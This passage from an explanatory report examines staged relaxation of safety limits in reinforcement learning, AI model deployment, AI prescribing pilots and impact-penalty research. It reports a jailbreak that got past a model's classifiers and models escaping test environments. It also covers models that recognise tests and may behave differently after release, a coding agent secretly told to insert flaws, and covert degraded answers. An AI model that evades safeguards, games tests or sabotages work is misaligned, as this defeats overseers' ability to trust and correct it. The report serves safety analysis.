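| Strict limit throughout | 5 | 0.6 s | 61% | 61% |
| Tightening limit | 3 | 0.6 s | 74% | 74% |

Strict training took a long time to produce any reward because the untrained model almost never gave a correct answer that was short enough. With the tightening limit, the model kept earning rewards, and it ended up nearly as accurate as the original while answering about 12 times as fast. A fixed exponential schedule gave inconsistent results when each problem had its own limit, which adds to the RiverGrid evidence for adapting the schedule to the learner.

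*Train Long, Think Short* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a fixed schedule. Models whose token budget fell from 256 to 87 during training were more accurate on two sets of maths problems than models trained with a budget of 87 throughout. An overlong answer during training wastes only a little computing time, so a cautious start would not have prevented any serious harm.

### Legged robots and the case for relaxing

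Harm during training matters for walking robots because a fall that is harmless in a simulator can break a real machine. In *P2BPO*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey use a penalty that starts low and rises as the policy violates its limit. They tested it on eight simulated tasks, including running with a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They report that on seven of the tasks, it earned the most reward among the methods that met the limit. This is weak evidence for the schedule itself, because they compared their method with other algorithms rather than with the same algorithm under a constant penalty, and every method finished the humanoid task with zero safety cost.

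Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, take the opposite approach to limit falls during training. A recovery controller takes over when the robot strays too far from standing upright, and the allowed distance grows during training. On a simulated four-legged robot, gradually increasing the distance led to a reward of 2,938 and 1,058 falls, while allowing the full distance from the start led to a reward of 305 and 30,305 falls. Here the cautious start improved both the final policy and the safety of training. It depended on already having a working recovery controller, although 8.7% of that controller's interventions on this robot ended in a fall.

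### What decides between the two orders

None of these experiments tested both orders on the same task with the same algorithm, and no published comparison seems to have done so. Shperberg and colleagues tried only limits that stay constant or fall. Daneshmand and colleagues compared a growing region with constant ones. On a task called CarPush, Simmer, which raises its budget, cut average costs by 28%, and the ADRC method, which lowers its target, cut them by 14%, both relative to versions of PID Lagrangian. But the two teams used different software, and the ADRC method also changes how λ responds to costs, so we can't tell from these figures which order is better.

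A fair comparison would have to separate safety during training from the quality of the final policy. Simmer's rising schedule had an average budget of 17.5. A mirror-image schedule that fell from 40 to 25 would average 32.5. If both policies used their full budgets, the falling schedule would incur almost twice the cost during training, whatever the algorithm. Relaxing therefore has an advantage wherever training can do harm, provided the policy can keep to the strict initial budget. We don't yet know which order produces the better final policy.

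Results from harmless simulators are little help when training can hurt someone or break something. *Safety Modulation* (2025) sets its cost limit too high at first, partly because early estimates of danger are unreliable and could penalise the policy too heavily. CAP and SafeOpt instead become more cautious when estimates are unreliable. Both responses are reasonable. In a simulator, underestimating danger does no harm and overestimating it wastes learning time, but on a real machine an underestimate may cause an accident.

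The simulator also has to be accurate, because a tightening schedule tends to leave the policy close to the limit. If the limit is 25 and the policy's cost is 24 in simulation, a real cost 20% higher would be 28.8. Tightening the limit to 20 in the simulator would keep the real cost to 24, but the policy would give up some reward. This only works if the designers can guess the size of the error, and a hazard missing from the simulator could add any amount of cost.

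Starting cautious and relaxing later also requires a known safe starting point. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) addresses the case where there isn't one. Its algorithm tends to treat states as safe at first and aims only to keep the total of all violations small.

It is hardest to predict whether a policy will unlearn what it did under loose limits. The policies didn't unlearn it in the one-tile river or the guarded maze. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that training on reward can make a policy more likely to cross boundaries even when the policy receives the rules, although the experiment didn't go on to tighten them. However, *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* proves that an unsafe policy becomes safe if training removes every episode over the limit and keeps the rest in proportion. This requires some episodes within the limit,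 and a policy that wades through the river every time has none. That is why the adaptive schedule's added noise, or a simulator with more frequent dangers, can matter more than the speed of tightening.

A team can use both orders in turn. It can start with a loose limit in a simulator and tighten it until the policy meets it by a comfortable margin, then give that policy little freedom on the real machine and allow more as real data arrive. The loose phase then happens where mistakes do no physical damage, and work on the real machine starts with a policy that could already search widely for a good solution.

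## How have deployed AI systems been relaxed in stages?

After a company has trained a model, it can still decide who may use it, which requests it answers and how closely people check its work. Companies and regulators have begun to loosen these precautions in steps. The evidence is less clear than in the experiments above, because nobody releases the same model twice under different rules, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

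An early example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It watched for misuse, found no strong evidence of it, and published the other three in May, August and November. Outside researchers had to wait nine months for the full model. OpenAI couldn't have reversed any of these steps, because people who have downloaded a model can keep running it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now keep their strongest models on computers they control, so they can tighten the limits again after loosening them.

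### Strict until shown otherwise

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these were meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop outsiders from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy required them for any model that had reached certain thresholds of dangerous ability or that the company couldn't yet show was far enough below those thresholds. This is similar to the pessimistic estimates in CAP and SOOPER, which treat uncertainty as danger. The policy also allowed looser rules if the company found that the model was well below the thresholds.

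OpenAI loosened a different kind of restriction in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to guess a user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. A refusal would fail someone preparing a holiday show or doing a school project, but a full answer may help someone build explosives.

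*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes refusal training as brittle when users hide their intent, and as especially unsuitable for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help an attacker. Safe-completion training restricts what the answer contains rather than which requests the model answers. It rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within safety constraints, which is the same form of problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training. The model still needs judgement, because it now has to recognise how much detail is dangerous.

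OpenAI's next relaxation had a less clear basis. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would become less restrictive in most conversations. He said the company had made it very cautious because of concerns about users' mental health, and acknowledged that this made it less useful to many users without mental health problems. He said the company could now loosen the restrictions because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. He did not quantify the improvement or say what level of harm would bring the restrictions back. OpenAI did not publish test results for an updated model until about two weeks after the announcement.

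### From selected organisations to everyone

Anthropic's releases in 2026 form a longer sequence, in which the company and the US government moved the caution setting in both directions.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April | Selected organisations get Claude Mythos Preview | Starting point |
| 9 June | Everyone gets Claude Fable 5, but a weaker model answers on some topics | Looser |
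| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 after a government order | Tighter |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity filter | Tighter than at launch |
| 7 August | A new biology filter intervenes much less often | Looser |
| Later, with Fable 5.1 | Users can search for software vulnerabilities | Looser |
| November | Anthropic discloses a pause on general release of new frontier models | Tighter |

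Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to people who defend computer systems and to companies that provide critical software, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The group later grew to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer all its users the same level of ability once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

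In June it decided that it had them, and released one model in two versions, Mythos 5 for the approved organisations and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. This resembles SOOPER's fallback to its baseline policy, but the restrictions don't loosen automatically. Anthropic's staff have to decide to change a classifier and then retrain it.

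The evidence for releasing Fable 5 came from attempts to misuse it. The main concern was a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one, in a program that paid for discoveries, and found none. Another outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks, although nobody tried to evade them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing.

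Anthropic also blocked many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these its "safety margin", though this margin is made up of requests, not units of cost. It works like the buffer around the stairwell in the earlier example of a teacher and a robot, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier is still likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than in any earlier launch.

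On average, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most users rarely saw an intervention, but a biologist would have seen one for nearly every professional question. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. With earlier models it had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. The general release therefore widened access to the model while tightening the rules for biology.

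Anthropic's defence is that the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months longer. The improved biology classifier was ready on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, and nobody had access for 19 of those days anyway. By this rough count, if Anthropic had waited for the classifier, people with no interest in biology would have lost 40 days of access. Biologists would have lost little, since they were getting answers from the older model either way.

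### A suspension after three days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out every user.

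Anthropic's own tests suggested that the danger was small. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and two from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, the Amazon researchers had entered the buffer without reaching anything that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic had a stake in this conclusion, since the government had restricted its product. Still, comparing the model with weaker ones is a sensible test, because withdrawing a model does little to protect anyone if the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get.

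The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. The stricter classifier raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

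Simmer lowers its budget in proportion to how far costs exceed it. In June there was no agreed scale of this kind, so a finding that Anthropic regarded as minor led to a complete shutdown. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools;
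- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Jailbreaks with the highest scores would trigger immediate countermeasures, and a narrow jailbreak that unlocks only what weaker models can already do would presumably get a routine fix. This would provide a rule for when to tighten restrictions again, which most of the releases described here lacked.

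OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's full public launch in June at the government's request, according to a Reuters report cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. A small group of vetted partners got access first, and OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. Delaying a model's launch is much less disruptive than withdrawing it later, because nobody depends on it yet.

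### Blocking less

A developer can reduce false alarms by accepting more risk or by building a better classifier. Suppose a model gets 10,000 biology questions a day, 10 of them dangerous, and its classifier blocks 6,000, including all 10. The developer could raise the threshold for blocking until the classifier blocks only 900, but 2 of the dangerous questions might then get through. A retrained classifier that better distinguishes dangerous questions from safe ones might also block 900 and still catch all 10, and users would notice the same improvement in both cases.

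Anthropic says its August update was of the second kind. The company rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so it remained unsuitable for professional research and drug development.

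The update is more convincing about usefulness than about safety. Anthropic gives a figure for the interventions it avoided but describes the safety check only in words, saying that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful material and for research with both harmful and legitimate uses. An outsider can't tell how many dangerous requests the old and new versions miss. Anthropic may have good reason to keep such details private, since they could help an attacker, but then the public has to trust the company's judgement.

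The next relaxation came with the model's successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that people using Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 help users find vulnerabilities in software, though not write code to exploit them. If 30 of every 100 interventions had involved people looking for flaws in their own programs, allowing that activity would remove all 30 without making the classifier any more accurate. The 60% figure may also overstate the relaxation, because the baseline is the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which the company had made stricter in July.

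In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had mostly found vulnerabilities. This means that within months Anthropic openly permitted much of the behaviour that had preceded the suspension. The ban and the later permission are compatible if the original ban was part of the buffer, as the company maintains. Before the release, two outside organisations tested the new safeguards, and a third company ran automated attacks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

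Unlike the relaxations in reinforcement learning, this one changed the system along with the limit. Simmer raises the budget for a policy it has just observed, whereas Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5, and Anthropic describes its cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. The classifiers' record with the old model is therefore only indirect evidence of how they will perform with the new one.

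Anthropic relaxes the limits for certain users whose work the filters still obstruct. Vetted security specialists and life scientists can apply to use the same model with fewer restrictions in their own field. The other safeguards still apply, so a biologist in such a program remains subject to those on hacking. Vetting helps with the problem OpenAI described, that harmless and harmful users send the same request, because it gives the company evidence about the person as well as the words. But it leaves out anyone who hasn't passed the checks, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of organisations in the United States.

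### A schedule counted in patients

Anthropic has no public timetable for its relaxations. Utah's trials of AI prescribing do have one. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company that wants to test an AI service, and in October 2026 it let a company called Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

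| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a sample each week |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. In the first stage, a mistake the physician notices does no harm. In the second, the patient may already be using the wrong treatment when the physician finds the mistake. In the third, most mistakes will go unreviewed unless a patient complains.

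The first two stages include too few patients to detect rare mistakes reliably. If a physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first stage and a 39% chance of appearing by the end of the second. If the service then treats 200 patients a week and a physician checks 20 of them, the error would happen about once every five weeks but appear in the sample only about once every 50 weeks, which is nearly the full length of the trial. These calculations assume that the physician recognises every mistake.

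That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild, and the short list of treatments probably does as much for safety as the reviews do. But a patient count determines only how much evidence to collect. A complete rule would also set an error rate at which the next stage is postponed or the previous one is restored.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds protections that don't depend on the counts. It lasts 12 months and binds the company to its written safety protocol. Every party must sign any change to that protocol, so the company can't reduce the reviews by itself, and the state needs the company's consent to amend them. The company's terms of service can't exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, which gives the company a financial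 reason to find rare errors even after physicians stop reviewing every case.

Utah had already tried a similar schedule for repeat prescriptions. That trial, with the company Doctronic, began in December 2025 and covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Accounts of its stages differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then of a random sample of about 10%.

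With ten classes of drug, the law firm's version would require 2,500 advance checks instead of 250. Under a single count for all patients, the first 250 might include very few people taking one of the riskier drugs. Under the law firm's version, a good record with one class of drug would not count as evidence about another. SafeOpt is similarly careful, using a safe test to certify only settings close to the one tested.

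Fortune (2026) reported that physicians' groups objected to the Doctronic trial and warned that it put patients at risk. State officials replied that it would cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and relieve doctors, especially in rural areas with too few of them. Loosening the rules late can also harm patients who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. In the acne trial, the AI makes a harder decision because no doctor has already chosen the drug, yet fewer patients have advance approval, only 100. The lower stakes may justify the smaller number, but it would be hard to defend for a more dangerous class of drugs.

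### Who decides when to loosen

A company usually earns more when it loosens its own limits. Goldman (2026) noted that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic addressed the general concern about commercial motives in its launch announcement, saying that it had put safety first and made the safeguards stricter than ideal. It also said that it wanted to release the model quickly. These two aims conflicted less than they might have, because broad filters let the company launch before it had precise ones.

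Users had a separate reason to distrust one of the launch restrictions, because Anthropic had written in a technical document that the model would recognise requests related to building advanced language models and answer them less effectively without telling the user. After protests, the company made these limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. Hidden limits are a particular problem for a strategy that relies on relaxing later. People who don't know that a filter has weakened an answer can't report a false alarm, so the developer loses the evidence it needs to correct the filter.

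Commercial interest didn't always lead to loosening. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The measures he announced apply caution at several points:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for them.
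- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.
- It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights from theft and improve its alignment.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

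*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. However, the delay followed a summer in which models from several companies had escaped their test environments. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

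Only some of these measures depend on results. The 14-day wait ends on schedule however the tests go, unless the company decides to extend it. Amodei said the training delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. The release pause depends entirely on when the company judges that the classifiers are good enough. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that they were not at "the standard that we believe more capable models require".

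Anthropic announced the pause less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the share price rose on the news. Caution therefore doesn't always lower a company's share price. The rise also makes the pause weaker evidence that Anthropic will accept a real loss for the sake of safety.

In a critical commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but argues that at other times it doesn't. He considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" and says that by competing to lead the field, it encourages others to race. Amodei agrees that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leading company can also persuade competitors to copy its precautions, for instance by attracting employees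 who care about them.

He proposes to do more than set an example. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access to its models similar to that of employees, which should let them examine unpublished evidence. He has also called for legislation that could give a federal centre the power to decide when a pause in training is warranted, so that the decision would no longer rest only with companies that lose money by waiting.

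## Does safe behaviour at one level of caution show that the next is safe?

A company or government that decides to loosen a system's limits will usually cite the system's good behaviour under the current ones. That record is evidence about the current level of caution, but it is evidence about the next level only if something constrains how much the system's behaviour can change between the two.

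### Turning down an impact penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider an AI so powerful that even a harmless goal becomes dangerous. If its goal is to filter spam from an email account, for instance, it might shut down the internet. They propose penalising the AI for changing the world, so that it maximises:

u − μ × R

Here u measures success at the goal, R measures the AI's impact, and μ is the caution setting. To estimate R, the AI compares the likely future with one in which it never turned on. One version of this comparison would track billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, because an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them.

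An operator could start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the most obvious option, but they don't think it is especially safe. They say the range of μ between useless and dangerous could be extremely narrow, although people may imagine it as wide. The operator might lower μ a million times while the AI remains useless, then skip the safe range on the next step and make the AI dangerous.

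For example, suppose the AI can do nothing, which scores 0, or choose one of two plans. The modest plan has a u of 0.5 and an impact of 2, while the drastic plan has a u of 1 and an impact of 8. As μ falls, the modest plan starts to score better than doing nothing at 0.25, and the drastic plan starts to score better than the modest one at about 0.083. Between those values, the AI chooses the modest plan, so it is both useful and safe.

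If the modest plan instead has an impact of 5, it becomes worthwhile only below 0.1. The drastic plan becomes worthwhile below 0.125 and remains the better option at every lower setting. The AI therefore goes directly from doing nothing to the drastic plan, however small the operator's steps are. A safe zone exists only if the modest plan achieves more per unit of impact than the drastic one.

Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping u at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. This helps because the drastic plan can then add little to u. If the modest plan in the first case had a u of 0.95 instead of 0.5, the safe zone would extend from 0.475 down to about 0.008.

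Their more basic objection is that there may be no safe zone. If people find out that the AI has done anything useful, the news alone could affect economic policy and the future of AI research, so every useful action might have a large impact. They therefore suggest keeping the penalty strong and exempting one intended effect. For example, designers could leave the content of a message out of R. The penalty would still block the AI's other routes of influence, but the message itself could be dangerous.

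Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, add that an operator may not notice when the AI has left the safe zone, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that people can't. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In their example, a self-driving car that stops acting as it enters a bend will crash. Starting with a very large μ is therefore unsafe for a system like that.

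### Penalising changes in what an agent can do

Tracking billions of quantities is impractical. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents a measure of impact that researchers can test, known as attainable utility preservation (AUP). It gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them:

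reward − λ × (total change in ability ÷ total ability if the agent does nothing)

Suppose an agent that does nothing now could earn 10 points on one extra goal and 6 on another. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it would stay stuck, lowers the 10 to 4. The total change is 6 out of 16, or 0.375, and multiplying this by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.25 points. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, but people lose the ability to correct it.

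Turner tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In most of them, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which ended the episode. After that, it could achieve none of its extra goals, so the fraction in the formula was exactly 1. Finishing was worth 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. The designer therefore knows where the useless range ends, but Armstrong and Levinstein's operator can't know this. Turner suggests lowering λ until the agent becomes effective. In the world with the crate, side effects appeared only when λ was small, so there was a safe zone.

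With λ at 0.67 and 30 random extra goals, a version that planned nine steps ahead got the best result in all five worlds. Among other things, it avoided trapping the crate, bumping into a person and disabling its off switch. An ordinary learning agent got the best result in only two of them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later reported that one random extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects in more complicated worlds.

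A simpler version of AUP, which didn't plan ahead, failed only in the world with the off switch, where it left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. The agent could reach its goal there only by disabling the switch, so lowering λ took this version directly from useless to harmful. The planning version left the switch alone at a λ of 0.67 because it compared the longer-term results of disabling it and doing nothing. A better measure of impact can therefore make a given setting safer, but it can't create a safe way to reach the goal.

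Turner also knew in advance which side effect to look for in each world and deducted 2 points for it from a score the agent couldn't see. An operator lowering λ on a real system would have to recognise side effects without knowing in advance which ones to look for.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty weight, λ, according to observed failures. Several weaker AI models score each action that a stronger one proposes. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a safe default. After each action, λ changes by much the same rule as the moving penalty weight in a CMDP. The rule uses a loss of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in place of the average cost, and the violation rate people are willing to accept, α, in place of the budget.

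With a step size η of 0.3 and α of 0.05, each safe action lowers λ by 0.015 and each violation raises it by 0.285, so 19 safe actions cancel out one violation. The method loosens after every safe action and usually keeps loosening until a violation occurs.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate over n actions is at most:

α + ((safe λ − starting λ)/η + 1)/n

The safe λ is a level at which the AI always chooses the default. If this level is 1 and η is 0.1, starting at 0 adds 11 percentage points to the permitted rate over 100 actions, while starting at 1 adds only one. A cautious start gives much better protection early on but makes no difference in the long run.

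They tested the method on a coding agent that had secret instructions to insert security flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. With a target of 5%, exactly 5.0% of the chosen solutions contained such a flaw, and the agent solved 14.3% of the tasks. It solved 12.0% when it always used the safe default. With no restrictions, it solved 29.0%, but 55% of the chosen solutions had a flaw. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it needs some violations to occur to find the right setting.

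### What a clean record proves

When a single failure would be unacceptable, people have to rely on trials in which nothing went wrong. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. After 300 such trials, people can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but only for the conditions they tested. The result also depends on both the policy and the restrictions placed on it. A delivery robot that steers badly may have hurt nobody because its speed was capped.

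If the operator relaxes the policy and no course of events becomes more than 10 times as likely as before, the bound on the chance of failure rises to 10%. This is because the total chance of failure is the sum of the chances of every course of events that ends in one, and each of these can grow at most tenfold. If the relaxed policy does something the old one never did, the ratio of new to old chances has no limit. The record then gives no bound, even if it contains 3 million trials instead of 300.

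The ratio applies to a whole sequence of decisions, so small changes multiply over a long task. If a system makes 20 decisions and the new policy makes each choice up to 1.2 times as likely, the whole sequence can become 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely. The upper bound on the failure rate from 300 trials without a failure would then rise from 1% to about 38%.

An operator can limit the risk by relaxing in stages and collecting a new record at each one. Suppose the final policy may make some events 1,000 times as likely as the first policy did, and the operator runs 300 clean trials before each step, which bounds the failure rate at about 1%. With three tenfold steps, the failure rate just after each step could be as high as 10%. With ten twofold steps, it could reach only 2%, but the operator needs about 3,000 clean trials in total instead of 900. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being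 wrong, so the chance of at least one wrong bound over ten stages could be about 40%. Bringing that below 5% would take about 530 clean trials per stage.

### Limiting the ratio by design

This reasoning is useful only if the operator knows the ratio. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the ratio in advance. It starts from a trusted source of plans, such as the ones people would write themselves, ranks the plans by expected reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source.

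For example, if a system has 1,000 equally likely plans and 10 are harmful, setting q = 0.1 makes it choose from the best 100. In the worst case, all 10 harmful plans are among them, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in the reward, and the chance of harm rises from 1% to 10%. Lowering q from 1 towards 0 therefore relaxes caution with a known worst case at every step. But at q = 0.01, only 10 plans are left, and all of them could be harmful.

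This works only if the system chooses whole plans at once. If it made 20 decisions separately with q = 0.5, the full sequence could be over a million times as likely as it would be under the trusted source. A quantilizer also can't choose an excellent plan that the trusted source would never produce. The KL penalty used in fine-tuning is looser because it limits only an average. An answer's probability can rise from one in a million to 1%, a ratio of 10,000, while adding only about 0.08 to the KL divergence.

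A small reduction in caution can cause a large increase in danger unless there is a limit on the ratio between the two. In the example with the impact penalty of 5 for the modest plan, lowering μ from 0.126 to 0.124 changes the AI's choice from doing nothing to the drastic plan. SafeOpt assumes a maximum slope, which rules out such jumps. Small steps let an operator see minor failures and stop before serious ones if danger grows smoothly, but they only postpone the failure if danger jumps.

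### An agent that assumes the worst about new events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that never takes a clean record as proof that something new is safe. The agent updates the probabilities of many possible models of the world as it learns. At each step it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

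An agent this pessimistic would explore very little, so it can defer to a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy. To decide whether to defer, it randomly picks one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to its current beliefs, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero.

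Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero over time and that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The safety guarantee is that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The proof uses a second world model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the accident happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until an accident happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so safe experience can't make the second less believable relative to the true one, and it stays among the models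 the agent considers. In the worst case, causing the accident then earns nothing, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

This works even if the designers can't define the accident or wouldn't recognise it straight away. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most:

(1 − β)/(c × w)

w is the probability the agent gives the true model at the start, and c is the twin's probability as a fraction of that. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure below 5% requires a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor makes every decision could raise w considerably before the agent takes over. If w reached 0.5, a β of 0.999975 would be enough.

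Nobody can run this agent except with very simple sets of models. The guarantee also requires the true model to be in the set, and it doesn't cover accidents that the mentor causes. For any given β, it is useful only for events whose twin has a large enough c, which may leave out very complicated events. The performance results describe only the long run, so they don't show how many questions the mentor must answer or how long the agent takes to catch up. Cohen and Hutter note that limits on regret are impossible in such general environments, because one early mistake can lead into a trap the agent can't escape.

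### When a model recognises a test

The bounds from clean trials assume that a system chooses its actions the same way during and after the trials. A model that recognises tests might violate this assumption. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model, if also capable of deception, may try to look harmless in a test and behave differently after release. It could then take actions that never appeared in testing, so the ratio of an action's probability after release to its probability in testing has no upper limit.

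There is already evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed this awareness in 1% to 2% of cases, and an experimental model showed it in 20.6%. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that leading models can distinguish tests from real use very reliably, and that some reason about how to respond.

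The proportion has since risen much further in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't mean the model was convinced it was being tested, and a suspicious model may still behave as it would elsewhere.

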